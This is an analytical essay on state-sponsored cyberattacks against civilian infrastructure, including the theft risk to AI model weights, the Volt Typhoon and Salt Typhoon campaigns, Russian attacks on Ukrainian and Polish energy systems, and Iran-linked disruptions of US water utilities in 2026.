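If resources matter more than sector, a civilian AI laboratory can face a stronger attacker than a minor military office does. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while an OC4 operation costs up to $10 million. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it fairly cheaply and without its maker's restrictions. Stealing a model like GPT-4 would therefore cost far less than training one if the first attempt succeeded, and slightly less even if it took seven attempts.

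A recruiting office in a small town has files a foreign spy might like to read, but a state seems unlikely to assign 100 specialists to it for a year. The office's network may also be easy to break into. The Defense Science Board reported that the Pentagon's own test teams, working for short periods with tools anyone could download, disrupted military exercises so badly that the organisers usually had to start again without the intrusion.

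But a minor office can be a way into something more important. The Board mentions that an infected flash drive led to a significant breach of the Pentagon's classified networks in 2008. If the recruiting office is connected to a command centre, its value to an attacker includes whatever the attacker can reach from there. It might then be at risk from a strong attacker, even if it might have been safe on an isolated network. The same is true of a small supplier with access to an AI company's computers, and RAND lists such suppliers among the ways a thief could reach a model.

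All this shows that a laboratory can be worth an expensive operation, but not that any state has mounted one. The framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sets out what an organisation would need to do if it wanted to protect something from an attacker of a given strength. They leave the organisation to judge which attackers to expect, and note that it might protect its model weights better than its research ideas if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. A defender therefore needs a view about an attacker's aims before using the scale.

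### Choosing where to spend the best operations

Even the richest states can't mount an OC5 operation against everyone. A single OC5 operation can cost $1 billion, as much as a hundred OC4 operations at the top of RAND's range, which would occupy 10,000 people for a year. RAND reports that the US Department of Defense set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. That would pay for fewer than four OC5 operations at full cost, although the spending on each would be spread over several years.

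A state therefore has to choose its targets, and sector may matter again in that choice. Suppose a government ranks all the foreign systems it would like to enter, gives the top five an OC5 operation each and the next 100 an OC4 operation each, and spends much less on the rest. The top five might well be nuclear command systems, submarine communications and the private messages of foreign leaders. Companies would be more likely to appear among the next 100. If so, a defender who knows that a system is military could infer quite a lot about its chance of facing an OC5 operation, but less about its chance of facing an OC4 one.

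People who put resources first can answer that the government ranks targets by value, and that many military systems happen to be valuable. If an AI company were worth more to the government than a submarine's radio, the OC5 operation would target the company. This is a good reply, but the company's security team can't see the ranking. The team does know its sector, which is at least a rough guide to what foreign governments want.

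Some targets aren't clearly civilian or military. RAND names Iran's nuclear programme among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment in security. Iran has always called the programme civilian, but its opponents suspected it was meant to produce weapons. The label probably didn't matter much to the attackers.

Finding out how states choose their targets would require a list of known OC5 operations and whom they targeted. Sector would be a useful guide at the top of the scale if nearly all the targets were armed forces and governments, but not if many were companies. Few of these operations become public, so any such list would be incomplete. It might also overstate the share of companies, which may be more willing than armies to publish what happened to them.

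States may also be able to run their best operations more often than the cost suggests. RAND notes that a state that has already invested heavily pays much less for each additional attack than its tools cost to develop. A flaw in widely used software can serve many operations, so a state that paid for a way into a general's phone could use it on an AI researcher's phone for very little extra money. In the Triangulation attack, someone infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a civilian security company. RAND cites the case to show that such weaknesses exist even in companies that take security very seriously.

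However, each use also risks revealing the method. Let V be what a successful attack is worth to the state, c the extra cost of carrying it out, p the chance that the victim discovers the method, and R what the method would still be worth in future operations. Leaving aside the chance that the attack fails, the state should use the method if V > c + pR. Suppose that c is $100,000 and R is $50 million. If the target rarely checks its systems and p is 1 percent, any prize worth more than $600,000 will do. If a watchful security team raises p to 20 percent, the prize has to be worth more than $10.1 million. (These figures are invented, and neither RAND nor the Defense Science Board uses this formula.)

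The calculation is the same for a bank and an army, which supports the view that sector doesn't matter in itself. It also suggests that defenders can discourage attackers from using rare methods by getting better at noticing them.

But a state is unlikely to use its best methods on its least watchful targets. The Board expected advanced attackers to try simpler methods before exposing their most sophisticated ones. If a waterworks still uses default passwords, a state has no reason to use more sophisticated methods there. Its attack would look like an amateur's, and an engineer who judged the attacker by the method would badly underestimate the state. If the waterworks changed its passwords, the state would have to decide whether the target was worth more effort. The sophistication of the attacks a defender sees therefore depends partly on its own defences.

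### How much "state-backed" tells a defender

The term "state-backed" covers everyone from a small contractor to the best unit of a major intelligence service. A contractor that sells stolen files to a ministry might have ten employees and operate at OC3. RAND places many of the leading state-sponsored groups, but not the less capable ones, at OC4. The Defense Science Board also expected America's rivals to use surrogates, outside groups that hack on a government's behalf.

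By RAND's scale, then, a foreign government's attack on a civilian system doesn't show that the system's operators faced the kind of opponent that an army would face in a major war. The people who took over the Unitronics controllers through default or missing passwords needed little more than an amateur's skills for that step, whoever was paying them. Schneider Electric's table, which puts nation states only at the highest level, would be misleading in such a case.

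The size of the operation also matters for policy. If a regulator required every civilian system that a state might attack to meet RAND's SL4, rural water districts with one to three technicians would have to build protections that RAND thinks are difficult even for wealthy AI companies. The ISA Security Compliance Institute's minimum of SL2 on the industrial scale is a more realistic starting point for most plants, though it would not stop a determined state. When a government warns utilities about foreign hackers, it would help to say roughly how large an operation to expect, because a manager who is told only the country will be unsure whether to change the passwords or rebuild the network.

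## Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon: Chinese access to civilian networks

Since 2023, American utilities have received repeated warnings about Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that Western governments accuse of preparing to disrupt civilian networks in a war. Its record is the fullest public evidence of what a state does inside such networks without disrupting them. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, has spied on phone networks around the world, and comparing the two helps distinguish spying from preparing for an attack.

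### From Guam to the mainland

On 24 May 2023, Microsoft exposed Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group based in China and active since mid-2021 (Microsoft, 2023). The group was breaking into organisations in Guam, a western Pacific island with large US air and naval bases, and elsewhere in the United States. Its victims included communications, transport and shipping companies, utilities, manufacturers, builders, IT firms, educational institutions and government bodies. Microsoft had "moderate confidence" that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

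But Microsoft also wrote that the group usually focused on espionage and seemed to want to spy on these victims too. Its account was consistent with both purposes, and much of the later argument is about how to weigh them.

Volt Typhoon hid its traffic by passing it through routers in homes and small offices, so that a connection from China could look like one from an American household. In December 2023 the FBI disabled one such relay network, the KV Botnet. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, announced the operation to Congress the following month, according to Defense One (2024). SC Media reported that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American network company Lumen, then blocked the group's attempts to rebuild the network. Black Lotus Labs' *KV-botnet* describes it as a service that several Chinese state groups used, so its loss affected more than one of them.

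Losing the routers didn't stop Volt Typhoon. By May 2024, officials were telling reporters that the group had several other covert networks. The group could presumably still get into its victims' systems too, because it held working passwords for them.

### How the group stays inside

In February 2024 US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published a much fuller account, CISA's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The US agencies had confirmed break-ins by Volt Typhoon, mainly at communications, energy, transport and water organisations, on the mainland and in territories including Guam. In some networks they found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

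The agencies describe a fairly consistent method. The hackers first study how the organisation's network fits together, who runs it and what normal use looks like. They get in by exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing device, such as a firewall. They look for an administrator's password and sign in with it. Then they copy the file that holds everyone's scrambled passwords and try to unscramble them on their own computers. With the passwords they recover, they can use the network much as the staff do.

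The hackers use a technique called living off the land, in which they rely on the network's own tools and accounts and rarely install malware, so malware scanners may find nothing. They also delete selected records of their activity. The agencies think that in some cases the hackers avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when an engineer's login might have set off an alarm. A utility can catch such an intruder only by noticing unusual activity on a familiar account. Microsoft advised that removing the intruder requires closing or changing every stolen account.

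Pre-positioning also needs upkeep, since staff change their passwords and companies replace their machines. In one network, Volt Typhoon probably copied the password file from three different servers over four years. In another, it copied the file twice in nine months. Maschmeyer associates waiting with a risk of discovery. Volt Typhoon accepted that risk for years and, in at least some lightly monitored networks, went undetected. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many footholds the group lost during that time.

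### Why the agencies ruled out ordinary espionage

The American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon's choice of targets and behaviour didn't fit traditional espionage. They judged with high confidence that it was positioning itself to reach and disrupt operational technology.

Part of their reasoning was that the hackers went quiet after stealing passwords and learning the layout of a network. Security companies that investigated other break-ins saw the same pattern and found no theft of data beyond the passwords. A spy who has spent months getting into an organisation normally starts copying its files, but these intruders came back to the same victims for years, mainly to check that their access still worked.

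The agencies also saw the hackers moving towards the systems that control machinery. The group tried manufacturers' default passwords on control equipment, and in one break-in it had reached a control system and could have moved on to another. The agencies warned that such access could let the group interfere with the cooling of server rooms or with energy and water controls.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks because it also fits espionage. A patient spy may go quiet for long periods, and a small company may interest a spy because it leads to a larger one. The agencies noted that some victims were small organisations that provided critical services to larger ones or to key locations. Military planners also collect information about an enemy's power grid in order to bomb it, and that is espionage too. The attempts to access control systems are stronger evidence, because a spy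 who wanted documents would have little reason to try the default password on a pump.

The agencies expressed confidence only about the positioning. They were concerned that China might use its access to cause disruption during geopolitical tensions or a military conflict. They described preparation, whereas the Russian attacks in Ukraine cut off electricity.

### Inside the control systems

Dragos (2026), an American industrial cybersecurity company, reported in February that a group it calls Voltzite had gone further. Voltzite shares technical features with Volt Typhoon, though Dragos does not call them the same group. Robert Lee, the company's chief executive, called them "highly correlated", according to Briefly's *China-linked crew embedded in US energy networks*, an aggregator's copy of a press report.

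In 2025, Voltzite entered the networks of American pipeline operators through the cellular devices that connect remote equipment. It moved from there to engineering workstations, the computers engineers use to set up the machinery. It copied configuration files and alarm data and investigated which operating conditions would make a process shut down.

Voltzite seems to have been learning how its victims' equipment works, knowledge that is of little use to a thief or to a spy interested in policy. Dragos therefore moved Voltzite from the first stage of an attack model, breaking into an industrial network, to the second, developing the means to attack the process that the network controls.

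Dragos also found that a separate group, Sylvanite, broke into organisations and handed its access to Voltzite. Dragos came across Sylvanite while responding to incidents at American electric and water utilities. A utility that discovers such a break-in may see only stolen passwords, with no sign yet of any interest in its control systems, and could easily mistake it for ordinary theft.

Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility serving two Massachusetts towns, is the best-known victim. RTO Insider's *Dragos Outlines Voltzite Electric Utility Breach* reported that Dragos considers the breach the first known Voltzite attack on an American electric utility. According to a Dragos case study, the intruders broke in to collect data on the utility's control systems. The utility, already a current or prospective Dragos customer, hurried to install the company's monitoring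 product while Dragos analysts helped it deal with the intruders.

This account comes from a seller describing its own customer, so it deserves some caution, but it fits what the agencies found elsewhere. The choice of victim is puzzling because two small towns in Massachusetts have no obvious part in a Pacific war. The hackers may have wanted to practise on equipment that larger utilities also use, or they may have targeted whatever was easy to enter.

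### Silent Train

In October 2026, Black Lotus Labs described Silent Train, its name for the relay network that Volt Typhoon has relied on since losing the KV Botnet. Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that the group builds a new chain of hijacked routers and other devices for its operations, then takes it apart afterwards. It can assemble a replacement in under two minutes, and a session lasts about four hours on average. Over three years, it has used more than 27 classes of device.

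Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* adds that as many as six relays stood between the hackers and a victim, the last of them in the United States. Each session targeted one to five organisations, often just one. The group also exploited at least four software flaws that the makers didn't yet know about. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that the group was making this effort just to hide, on top of the work of getting in.

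Black Lotus Labs has notified hundreds of victims, including phone companies, defence contractors, universities, government bodies, IT firms, and organisations in water, energy, transport and the emergency services. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), which summarised reporting by the trade publication Nextgov, most of the targets were US government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities had been affected.

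Horka warned that the findings "should not be interpreted as a complete census of Volt Typhoon activity". The chains vanish too quickly for anyone to count them all. Volt Typhoon scouted for targets through other networks and reserved Silent Train for breaking in, stealing passwords, taking data and returning to its victims. The list therefore probably leans towards the organisations the group valued most, and may underrepresent the small utilities it entered by easier routes.

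In 2024 the agencies stressed how little data the group took. If it was also removing data through Silent Train, it was probably spying on some victims while preparing to disrupt others, or doing both to the same ones. A defence contractor has more secrets worth stealing than a water company does. The newer evidence doesn't refute the agencies' judgement about utilities, but it makes "pre-positioning" a poor description of the group's activity as a whole.

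### Salt Typhoon and the phone companies

Salt Typhoon's purpose is easier to identify. Silent Push, a security company that tracks hackers' websites, reports in *Salt Typhoon and UNC4841* that the group has run successful campaigns in the United States and more than 80 other countries. The group obtained metadata, such as who contacted whom and when, on more than a million American mobile phone users. It also reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. Silent Push says the group is believed to work for China's Ministry of State Security.

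An intelligence service can use call records to learn which officials talk to each other, and a list of wiretaps could show which Chinese agents the United States has under surveillance.

Salt Typhoon, known mainly for attacks on phone companies, also reached a military network. A Department of Homeland Security memo made public in July 2025 described an extensive break-in at one state's Army National Guard, a reserve force, during 2024. The hackers collected the network's configuration and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state.

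DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon* links the group to private companies. It describes one, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, as having little legitimate business and as a likely front for the ministry. Another, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology, sells ordinary security services, such as testing customers' defences, alongside products that might help an intruder.

Volt Typhoon's and Salt Typhoon's footholds may look much alike to a phone company's engineers, since both depend on unnoticed access to important equipment. But Salt Typhoon used its access to collect information that was valuable at once, while the value of Volt Typhoon's access to utilities depended on a future crisis. However, a spy inside a telephone exchange could presumably also switch it off if ordered to. Investigators infer an intruder's purpose from its past behaviour, and a government can change that purpose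 much faster than a company can rebuild its network.

Critics who don't count espionage as an attack can reasonably exclude Salt Typhoon, but Volt Typhoon is harder to exclude because learning how to shut down a pipeline isn't a way of collecting secrets.

### QTFY and the companies behind the hackers

On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against a group it calls QTFY. According to CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*, the group worked through a front company in Nanjing that the Chinese government funded, and its members included former Chinese soldiers. The FBI said the group had broken into networks at the Departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services, the Federal Reserve and NASA, among others. It had also targeted banks, defence contractors, utilities, phone companies and hospitals. It tried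 and failed to get into the Senate's network in March and an American election system in June.

The campaign began in 2018. On one day in 2024, the group's scanning tool, QScan, processed more than two million tasks that looked for weaknesses or tried to exploit them. That September the hackers used flaws in one company's products to enter three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health and other organisations. Jones (2026) notes in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* that the court records also mention power companies.

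On the FBI's account, this is strong evidence that one organisation goes after both civilian and defence targets. Black Lotus Labs, which studied the same tools, describes a "quartermaster", a supplier that provides scanning and hidden relays to several Chinese groups but doesn't carry out the break-ins itself. If that is right, different groups may have attacked the military and civilian victims with the same equipment. Both sectors would then face the same capability, but the evidence would show less about any single group's intentions.

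Black Lotus Labs also found that the tool ran broad, continuous sweeps against American military networks, though strict filtering mostly blocked these sweeps. It sent quieter, more precise queries to companies, scientific bodies and infrastructure to find out what software they ran and where someone could get in remotely. The quality of the defence may explain this difference better than the sector does, because the researchers tie the broad sweeps to well-defended networks, which include federal civilian ones. That would make the difference weaker evidence for the sector view.

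Other cases show the same mixture of targets and of state agencies:

- Horka's team has followed Lilac Typhoon for more than four years. Horka, in *Lilac Typhoon Aboard the Indigo Train*, lists American and Taiwanese government, military, critical infrastructure and communications bodies among its targets.
- Flax Typhoon used a botnet called Raptor Train, whose main targets Mynavi News' *TP-LINK製ルータなど数十万台のデバイスの侵害発見、サイバー攻撃の兆候か* (2024) gives as military, government, university, telecoms, defence and IT organisations in the United States and Taiwan.
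- Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing security company, controlled Raptor Train, which had infected more than 200,000 devices, according to The Washington Times (2026).

In April 2026, agencies from ten countries issued a joint warning about networks of compromised devices. Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) quotes their description of these networks as a "low-cost, low-risk, deniable" way to connect across the internet. IT-Administrator's *Chinas stille Cyberwaffe* reports that, in the agencies' examples, Volt Typhoon used its network to prepare for attacks on infrastructure, while Flax Typhoon used a separate one for spying.

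American and allied agencies followed in October with an advisory on Integrity Technology Group, and the Justice Department seized seven internet domains that served its hacking tools. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026), a Substack summary of the court papers, reports that one tool scanned a power company in South Carolina and airports in Japan and Poland. The court papers don't establish that anyone broke into the power company or the airports, but investigators confirmed about 20 Taiwanese universities as victims of the company's other tool.

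The company also appears to have both civilian and military ties. According to Zhang, the US Treasury linked it in 2025 to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian service. Flax Typhoon, the group that used its botnet, has ties to the People's Liberation Army, according to *Κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026), an article in the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος that draws on the Financial Times. If both accounts are right, a contractor of the civilian service was equipping military hackers, and a defender would have trouble sorting even the attackers into civilian and military.

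### China's denials

China's government denies that it is behind Volt Typhoon. In 2024 its foreign ministry described the group as a criminal ransomware gang with no state sponsor. Chinese critics also object that Lumen's researchers tied the KV Botnet to Volt Typhoon because of similar techniques against victims in Guam and the use of Netgear devices in both cases, and that the US government then based its own measures on their report.

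The critics have a point about the botnet, since groups can share techniques and several did share that network. But the case against Volt Typhoon also rests on what American agencies found when they investigated the victims' networks. The ransomware explanation fits those findings badly, because a criminal gang has to reveal itself to get paid and Volt Typhoon spent years trying to stay hidden.

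Outsiders can't check the whole case because the agencies publish their conclusions and technical traces but not all the intelligence that points to Beijing. The QTFY affidavit is easier to examine, though it too gives only the prosecution's side. The Vanguard USA found no Chinese response in the reports it reviewed on Silent Train.

### Military objectives or civilian networks with military value?

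The dispute over what states have done inside civilian systems is about how they choose their targets. China might regard American civilian networks in general as wartime targets, or it might pick particular ones because the armed forces depend on them.

The law of war blurs the distinction between civilian and military targets. An object is a military objective, whoever owns it, if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A privately owned power line that feeds a naval base may qualify, but a small town's water supply normally wouldn't. The argument therefore depends on whether Chinese hackers have mainly targeted power lines that feed bases or have also targeted small towns' water supplies.

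Much of the evidence suggests that the hackers chose targets for their military value. Microsoft's report began with Guam. Help Net Security reports that Silent Train's operators most often targeted Hawaii, California and Texas, which have major bases, defence contractors and the supply networks that support American forces in the Pacific. According to officials cited in *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026), disrupting such networks could keep the US military from responding quickly in a conflict. Canada's cyber agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, which suggests that the group wasn't targeting just any Western utility it could enter.

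The locations of the victims need to be adjusted for population, however. California and Texas have about a fifth of the country's population, so they would rank high on almost any list of victims. Hawaii is more informative because it has only about 0.4 percent. If 30 of 300 known victims were there (invented figures, since the public accounts give no count by state), Hawaii would have 10 percent of the victims, 25 times its share of the population. Lumen could test the military explanation fairly easily by publishing victim counts by state, ideally alongside the number of utilities and companies in each.

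Littleton is hard to fit into this account, and so is a warning that federal officials gave Congress in January 2024. According to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), they said the campaign showed a new willingness to shut down infrastructure and cause panic in society. A government that wants panic doesn't need to target utilities near a naval base. A blackout in any town would help, and an easy attack on many poorly defended utilities might help more than a difficult one on a few important ones.

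On the public record, military value explains more of the targets than a general campaign against civilians does, especially the targets on which the group spent the most effort. The evidence is weakest for small utilities, because Lumen's method probably misses them and they may never discover an intruder. If investigators found many more cases like Littleton, far from any base and serving no important customer, a general campaign against civilians would become a more plausible explanation.

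This only partly supports the critics of the sector view. They are right that some civilian operators face a patient state opponent with a military purpose, and that calling a waterworks civilian does not protect it. But if China picks networks for their military value, the armed forces still influence which ones it targets, and a water district that supplies a base is a much more likely target than the average one. A utility manager would learn more about the risk from a list of customers than from the sector's name. If those customers include a port, a defence contractor or a military airfield, the manager has reason to expect the kind of intruder that Dragos found in the pipelines.

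## State attacks that cut power, water and phone service

Chinese hackers have spent years inside American utilities' networks without, as far as outsiders know, switching anything off. Russian hackers have cut off electricity and phone service in Ukraine, and Iranian hackers probably interfered with American water systems in July 2026. These cases are the best evidence on whether states with access to civilian systems hold back from harming civilians. But a short outage could mean either that the attackers chose to stop or that they failed to do more damage.

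### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at substations in three regions of Ukraine. ESET (2026), a Slovak security company, says that around 230,000 people lost power for several hours, and blames Sandworm. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the Russian military intelligence (GRU) unit behind Sandworm over this attack and the one that followed. Engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The hackers had also damaged the equipment used to control the substations remotely, so they evidently wanted the outage to last.

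On 17 December 2016, Sandworm cut off a transmission substation near Kyiv for about an hour, which removed roughly a fifth of the city's electricity. The hackers also tried to disable the devices that protect lines and transformers from dangerous currents, but this part of the attack failed because of mistakes in their software. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, argued in 2019 that they probably wanted the engineers to wreck their own equipment when they turned the power back on. If Slowik is right, the plan could have damaged the grid for months.

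Sandworm tried again to cut Ukraine's power six weeks after Russia's full invasion. Ukraine's computer emergency team said it had stopped software that was due to cause an outage on the evening of 8 April 2022. Ukrainian officials estimated that about two million people would have lost power. Mandiant later reported that the group did cause an outage on 10 October 2022, the day Russia fired dozens of missiles at cities and energy facilities across Ukraine. Mandiant didn't publish the number of people affected.

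These attacks don't look restrained, but Russia was involved in the fighting in Ukraine throughout, so they are weak evidence of how it treats countries it isn't fighting.

### Kyivstar

Hackers did far more damage to Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile phone company, on 12 December 2023. About 24 million subscribers lost service, and the company needed roughly a week to restore it fully. Some air-raid sirens and bank machines stopped working. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, the SBU, told Reuters that Sandworm was almost certainly responsible. He said the hackers had been inside the company's network since at least May and had wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers.

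Vitiuk also said that the attack had little effect on the armed forces, which didn't rely on commercial phone companies. If so, civilians suffered most of the harm from one of the most destructive hacks of the war. The hackers may have hoped to hurt the army and misjudged how much it used the network, but they must have known that millions of ordinary customers would lose service.

### Poland, December 2025

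Poland is a better test of peacetime restraint because it belongs to NATO and isn't at war with Russia. On 29 December 2025, during snow and cold weather, hackers attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million people. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

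The wind and solar farms lost contact with the grid operators but went on generating electricity. At the large heat plant, the hackers tried to erase the data on the company's computers, but security software blocked them. At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, they shut down the steam turbine and water treatment system and set new passwords to lock out the operators, according to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026). The staff restored the machines from backups while the hackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power. The staff first blamed a contractor who was doing maintenance. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that investigators took more than three months to work out what had happened.

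Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. The British government said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, and a Polish minister said it came "very close" to causing a blackout. But CERT Polska's analysis found that the grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating. The large plant's customers could still have lost their heating, a serious threat in late December.

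Investigators also disagreed about who did it:

- ESET blamed Sandworm with medium confidence, because the data-wiping software resembled the group's earlier tools. Dragos pointed to the same group, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*.
- CERT Polska traced the hijacked servers and routers that the hackers used, and found that they largely matched those of a group called Static Tundra. The Hacker News (2026) notes that analysts link this group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. CERT Polska found the similarities with Sandworm's software too weak to show whether Sandworm took part.
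- On 13 July 2026 Britain and EU member states formally blamed Center 16, as the UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* announced. Vladimir Putin had dismissed European accusations of sabotage and hacking as baseless a month earlier.

The FSB attribution seems the stronger of the two because a network of hijacked machines is harder to imitate than a general programming style, and governments presumably also had secret intelligence. Nobody has formally attributed the attack on the smaller plant, though CERT Polska traced it back through one of the same wind farms.

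Which of the two agencies was responsible matters for judging the attackers' restraint. Sandworm had been cutting off power for a decade. Static Tundra was known for its interest in energy companies, but CERT Polska says this is the first destructive attack publicly tied to it. If the FSB was responsible, a group that had appeared content to watch energy networks decided to break them, in a country with which Russia was not at war. Utilities that find a quiet intruder should take seriously the risk that it will become destructive.

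### Small American water systems

Attacks on American waterworks have so far been cruder. In November 2023 hackers broke into a controller at the Municipal Water Authority of Aliquippa, in Pennsylvania, and put an anti-Israel message on its screen. Newsmax's *Iranian-Linked Hackers Target US Water, Energy* (2026) connects the attack to a wider campaign against Israeli-made Unitronics controllers. US agencies attribute that campaign to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of its armed forces. Workers had to shut down a pumping station by hand, according to RedState's *Iran-Linked Hackers Are Targeting America's Water Systems* (2026). The authority reported no loss of drinking water.

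In January 2024 a water tank in Muleshoe, a Texas town of about 5,000 people, overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before staff disconnected the hacked equipment and switched to manual control. Residents still had tap water. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn claimed responsibility. The US Treasury sanctioned two of its members that July, and Britain sanctioned the same two people in 2026. An American indictment of December 2025 alleged that the GRU founded, funded and directed the group, a stronger claim than Mandiant had made.

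These hackers chose targets that were easy to enter and publicised what they did. It's hard to tell whether they held back, because someone who can overflow a tank may not know how to do anything worse, or may think a frightening video is enough.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. After that, Iran had much less reason to fear that hacking American utilities would provoke an attack. But American officials did not see an immediate surge in hacking, and the acting head of CISA said in March that activity was at "a steady state".

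On 7 April, the FBI, CISA and other agencies warned that a group linked to Iran had been disrupting industrial controllers at government, water and energy sites since March. The agencies said the group wanted to cause disruption inside the United States, according to Straight Arrow News' *Iran-linked hackers targeting critical US energy and water infrastructure*. Lyngaas (2026) reported in *Iran-linked hackers have disrupted multiple US industrial sites* that some oil, gas and water sites had to run their machinery by hand and that some victims lost money. The hackers also tried to erase companies' data, but his sources didn't know whether they succeeded. He called the campaign an escalation because it tested the safety systems that protect human life at these plants.

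The more serious wave hit Minnesota's water systems on 26 and 27 July. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* reports that staff in Braham noticed a malfunction in the well feeding the town's water tower, isolated the equipment and restarted the plant within 90 minutes. Nobody lost water, because the tower usually holds two days' supply. In Plymouth, the hackers reached equipment at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. The city disconnected the devices and ran them manually.

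Other places had more trouble, including lost water pressure, flooding and notices telling residents to boil their water, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*. Officials found no evidence that the drinking water was unsafe. Accounts conflict on whether some Minnesota communities asked residents to use less water. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Cyberattack Downs More Than 30 Water Utilities Simultaneously* (2026) reported that they did, but state officials said they knew of no such requests, according to Fox News' *At least seven states hit in water systems cyberattack linked to Iran*.

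The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies considered Iran the probable attacker in July but had not reached a definitive conclusion. President Trump instead blamed Minnesota's officials, calling them "grossly incompetent". TechRadar (2026) noted that no federal agency had formally named an attacker. Some observers suspected that Iran was retaliating for attacks on a water treatment plant in southern Iran. If so, the Iranian government may have considered civilian water a fair target because its enemies had attacked it first, which would be a bad sign for any rule against such attacks.

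By September the attempts had spread to American power and telephone companies, apparently without success, according to an NBC report relayed by the Greek news site Newsbomb. The same report says a hack shut down a British power station for four days in July, and that a Western official suspected Iran.

The table compares the main cases. The last column shows how long each failure lasted, which may be shorter than the time the victim needed for full repairs.

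| Attack | Blamed on, and by whom | People who lost service | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | Sandworm: ESET, US prosecutors | About 230,000 | Several hours |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | Sandworm: US prosecutors | Users of about a fifth of the city's power | About an hour |
| Ukrainian grid, April 2022 | Sandworm: Ukraine's emergency team | None, though about 2 million were at risk | Stopped in time |
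| Aliquippa, November 2023 | Group tied to Iran's IRGC: US agencies | None reported | No cut in supply reported |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | Sandworm: Ukraine's SBU | About 24 million | Days, up to a week |
| Muleshoe, January 2024 | Cyber Army of Russia Reborn: its own claim, US Treasury | None reported | Tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes |
| Polish energy, December 2025 | FSB: UK, EU states. Sandworm: ESET, Dragos | None | Short stoppage at one plant |
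| US water systems, July 2026 | Iran, probably: US intelligence | No published total | 90 minutes in Braham, unclear elsewhere |
| British power station, July 2026 | Iran, suspected: a Western official | Not reported | Four days |

The attack on the phone company Kyivstar was by far the largest of these. If its average customer lost service for two days and the average affected Ukrainian household in 2015 lost power for four hours (both rough guesses), the Kyivstar attack caused over a thousand times as many hours of lost service. People can manage without a phone more easily than without heating, but the gap is still enormous, and an average over all these cases would hide it.

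### Missiles and drones against the same grid

Russia has also bombed the Ukrainian grid. On 17 November 2022 President Zelensky said that more than 10 million people were without electricity after missile strikes, over 40 times the number affected in 2015. The International Energy Agency estimated that during 2022 and 2023 Russia occupied, destroyed or damaged about half of Ukraine's generating capacity, and damaged about half of its large substations with missiles and drones.

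Physical damage also lasts longer. An engineer can close a breaker that a hacker opened, but a burnt-out transformer has to be replaced, and a large one can take many months to build. In the winter of 2025–26, Russia again tried to knock out Kyiv's heat and power, partly to lower morale and force concessions in peace talks, according to a New York Times report quoted in ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid*.

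Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, compared the two kinds of attack in 2022. He concluded that Russia's destructive hacking may have modestly helped the first stage of the invasion but had done negligible damage since. The Kyivstar attack came a year later and would probably have changed his wording, but not his view of which kind did more harm.

Russia's missile strikes on Ukrainian power stations in winter are the best evidence against the idea that it spares civilians out of caution. A government that does this would not hold back its hackers for humanitarian reasons. So Russia's hackers must have done less damage than its missiles because hacking is harder, because Russia wanted its hackers for something else, or because missiles made hacking unnecessary.

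Russia can't bomb a Polish heat plant without risking war with NATO, and Iranian missiles can't yet reach the American mainland. Hacking is therefore one of the few ways Russia can damage Poland's utilities or Iran can damage those in the United States. Although hacking adds little to the damage in a country under bombardment, it may be the main threat to utilities elsewhere.

### Hacking and the fighting

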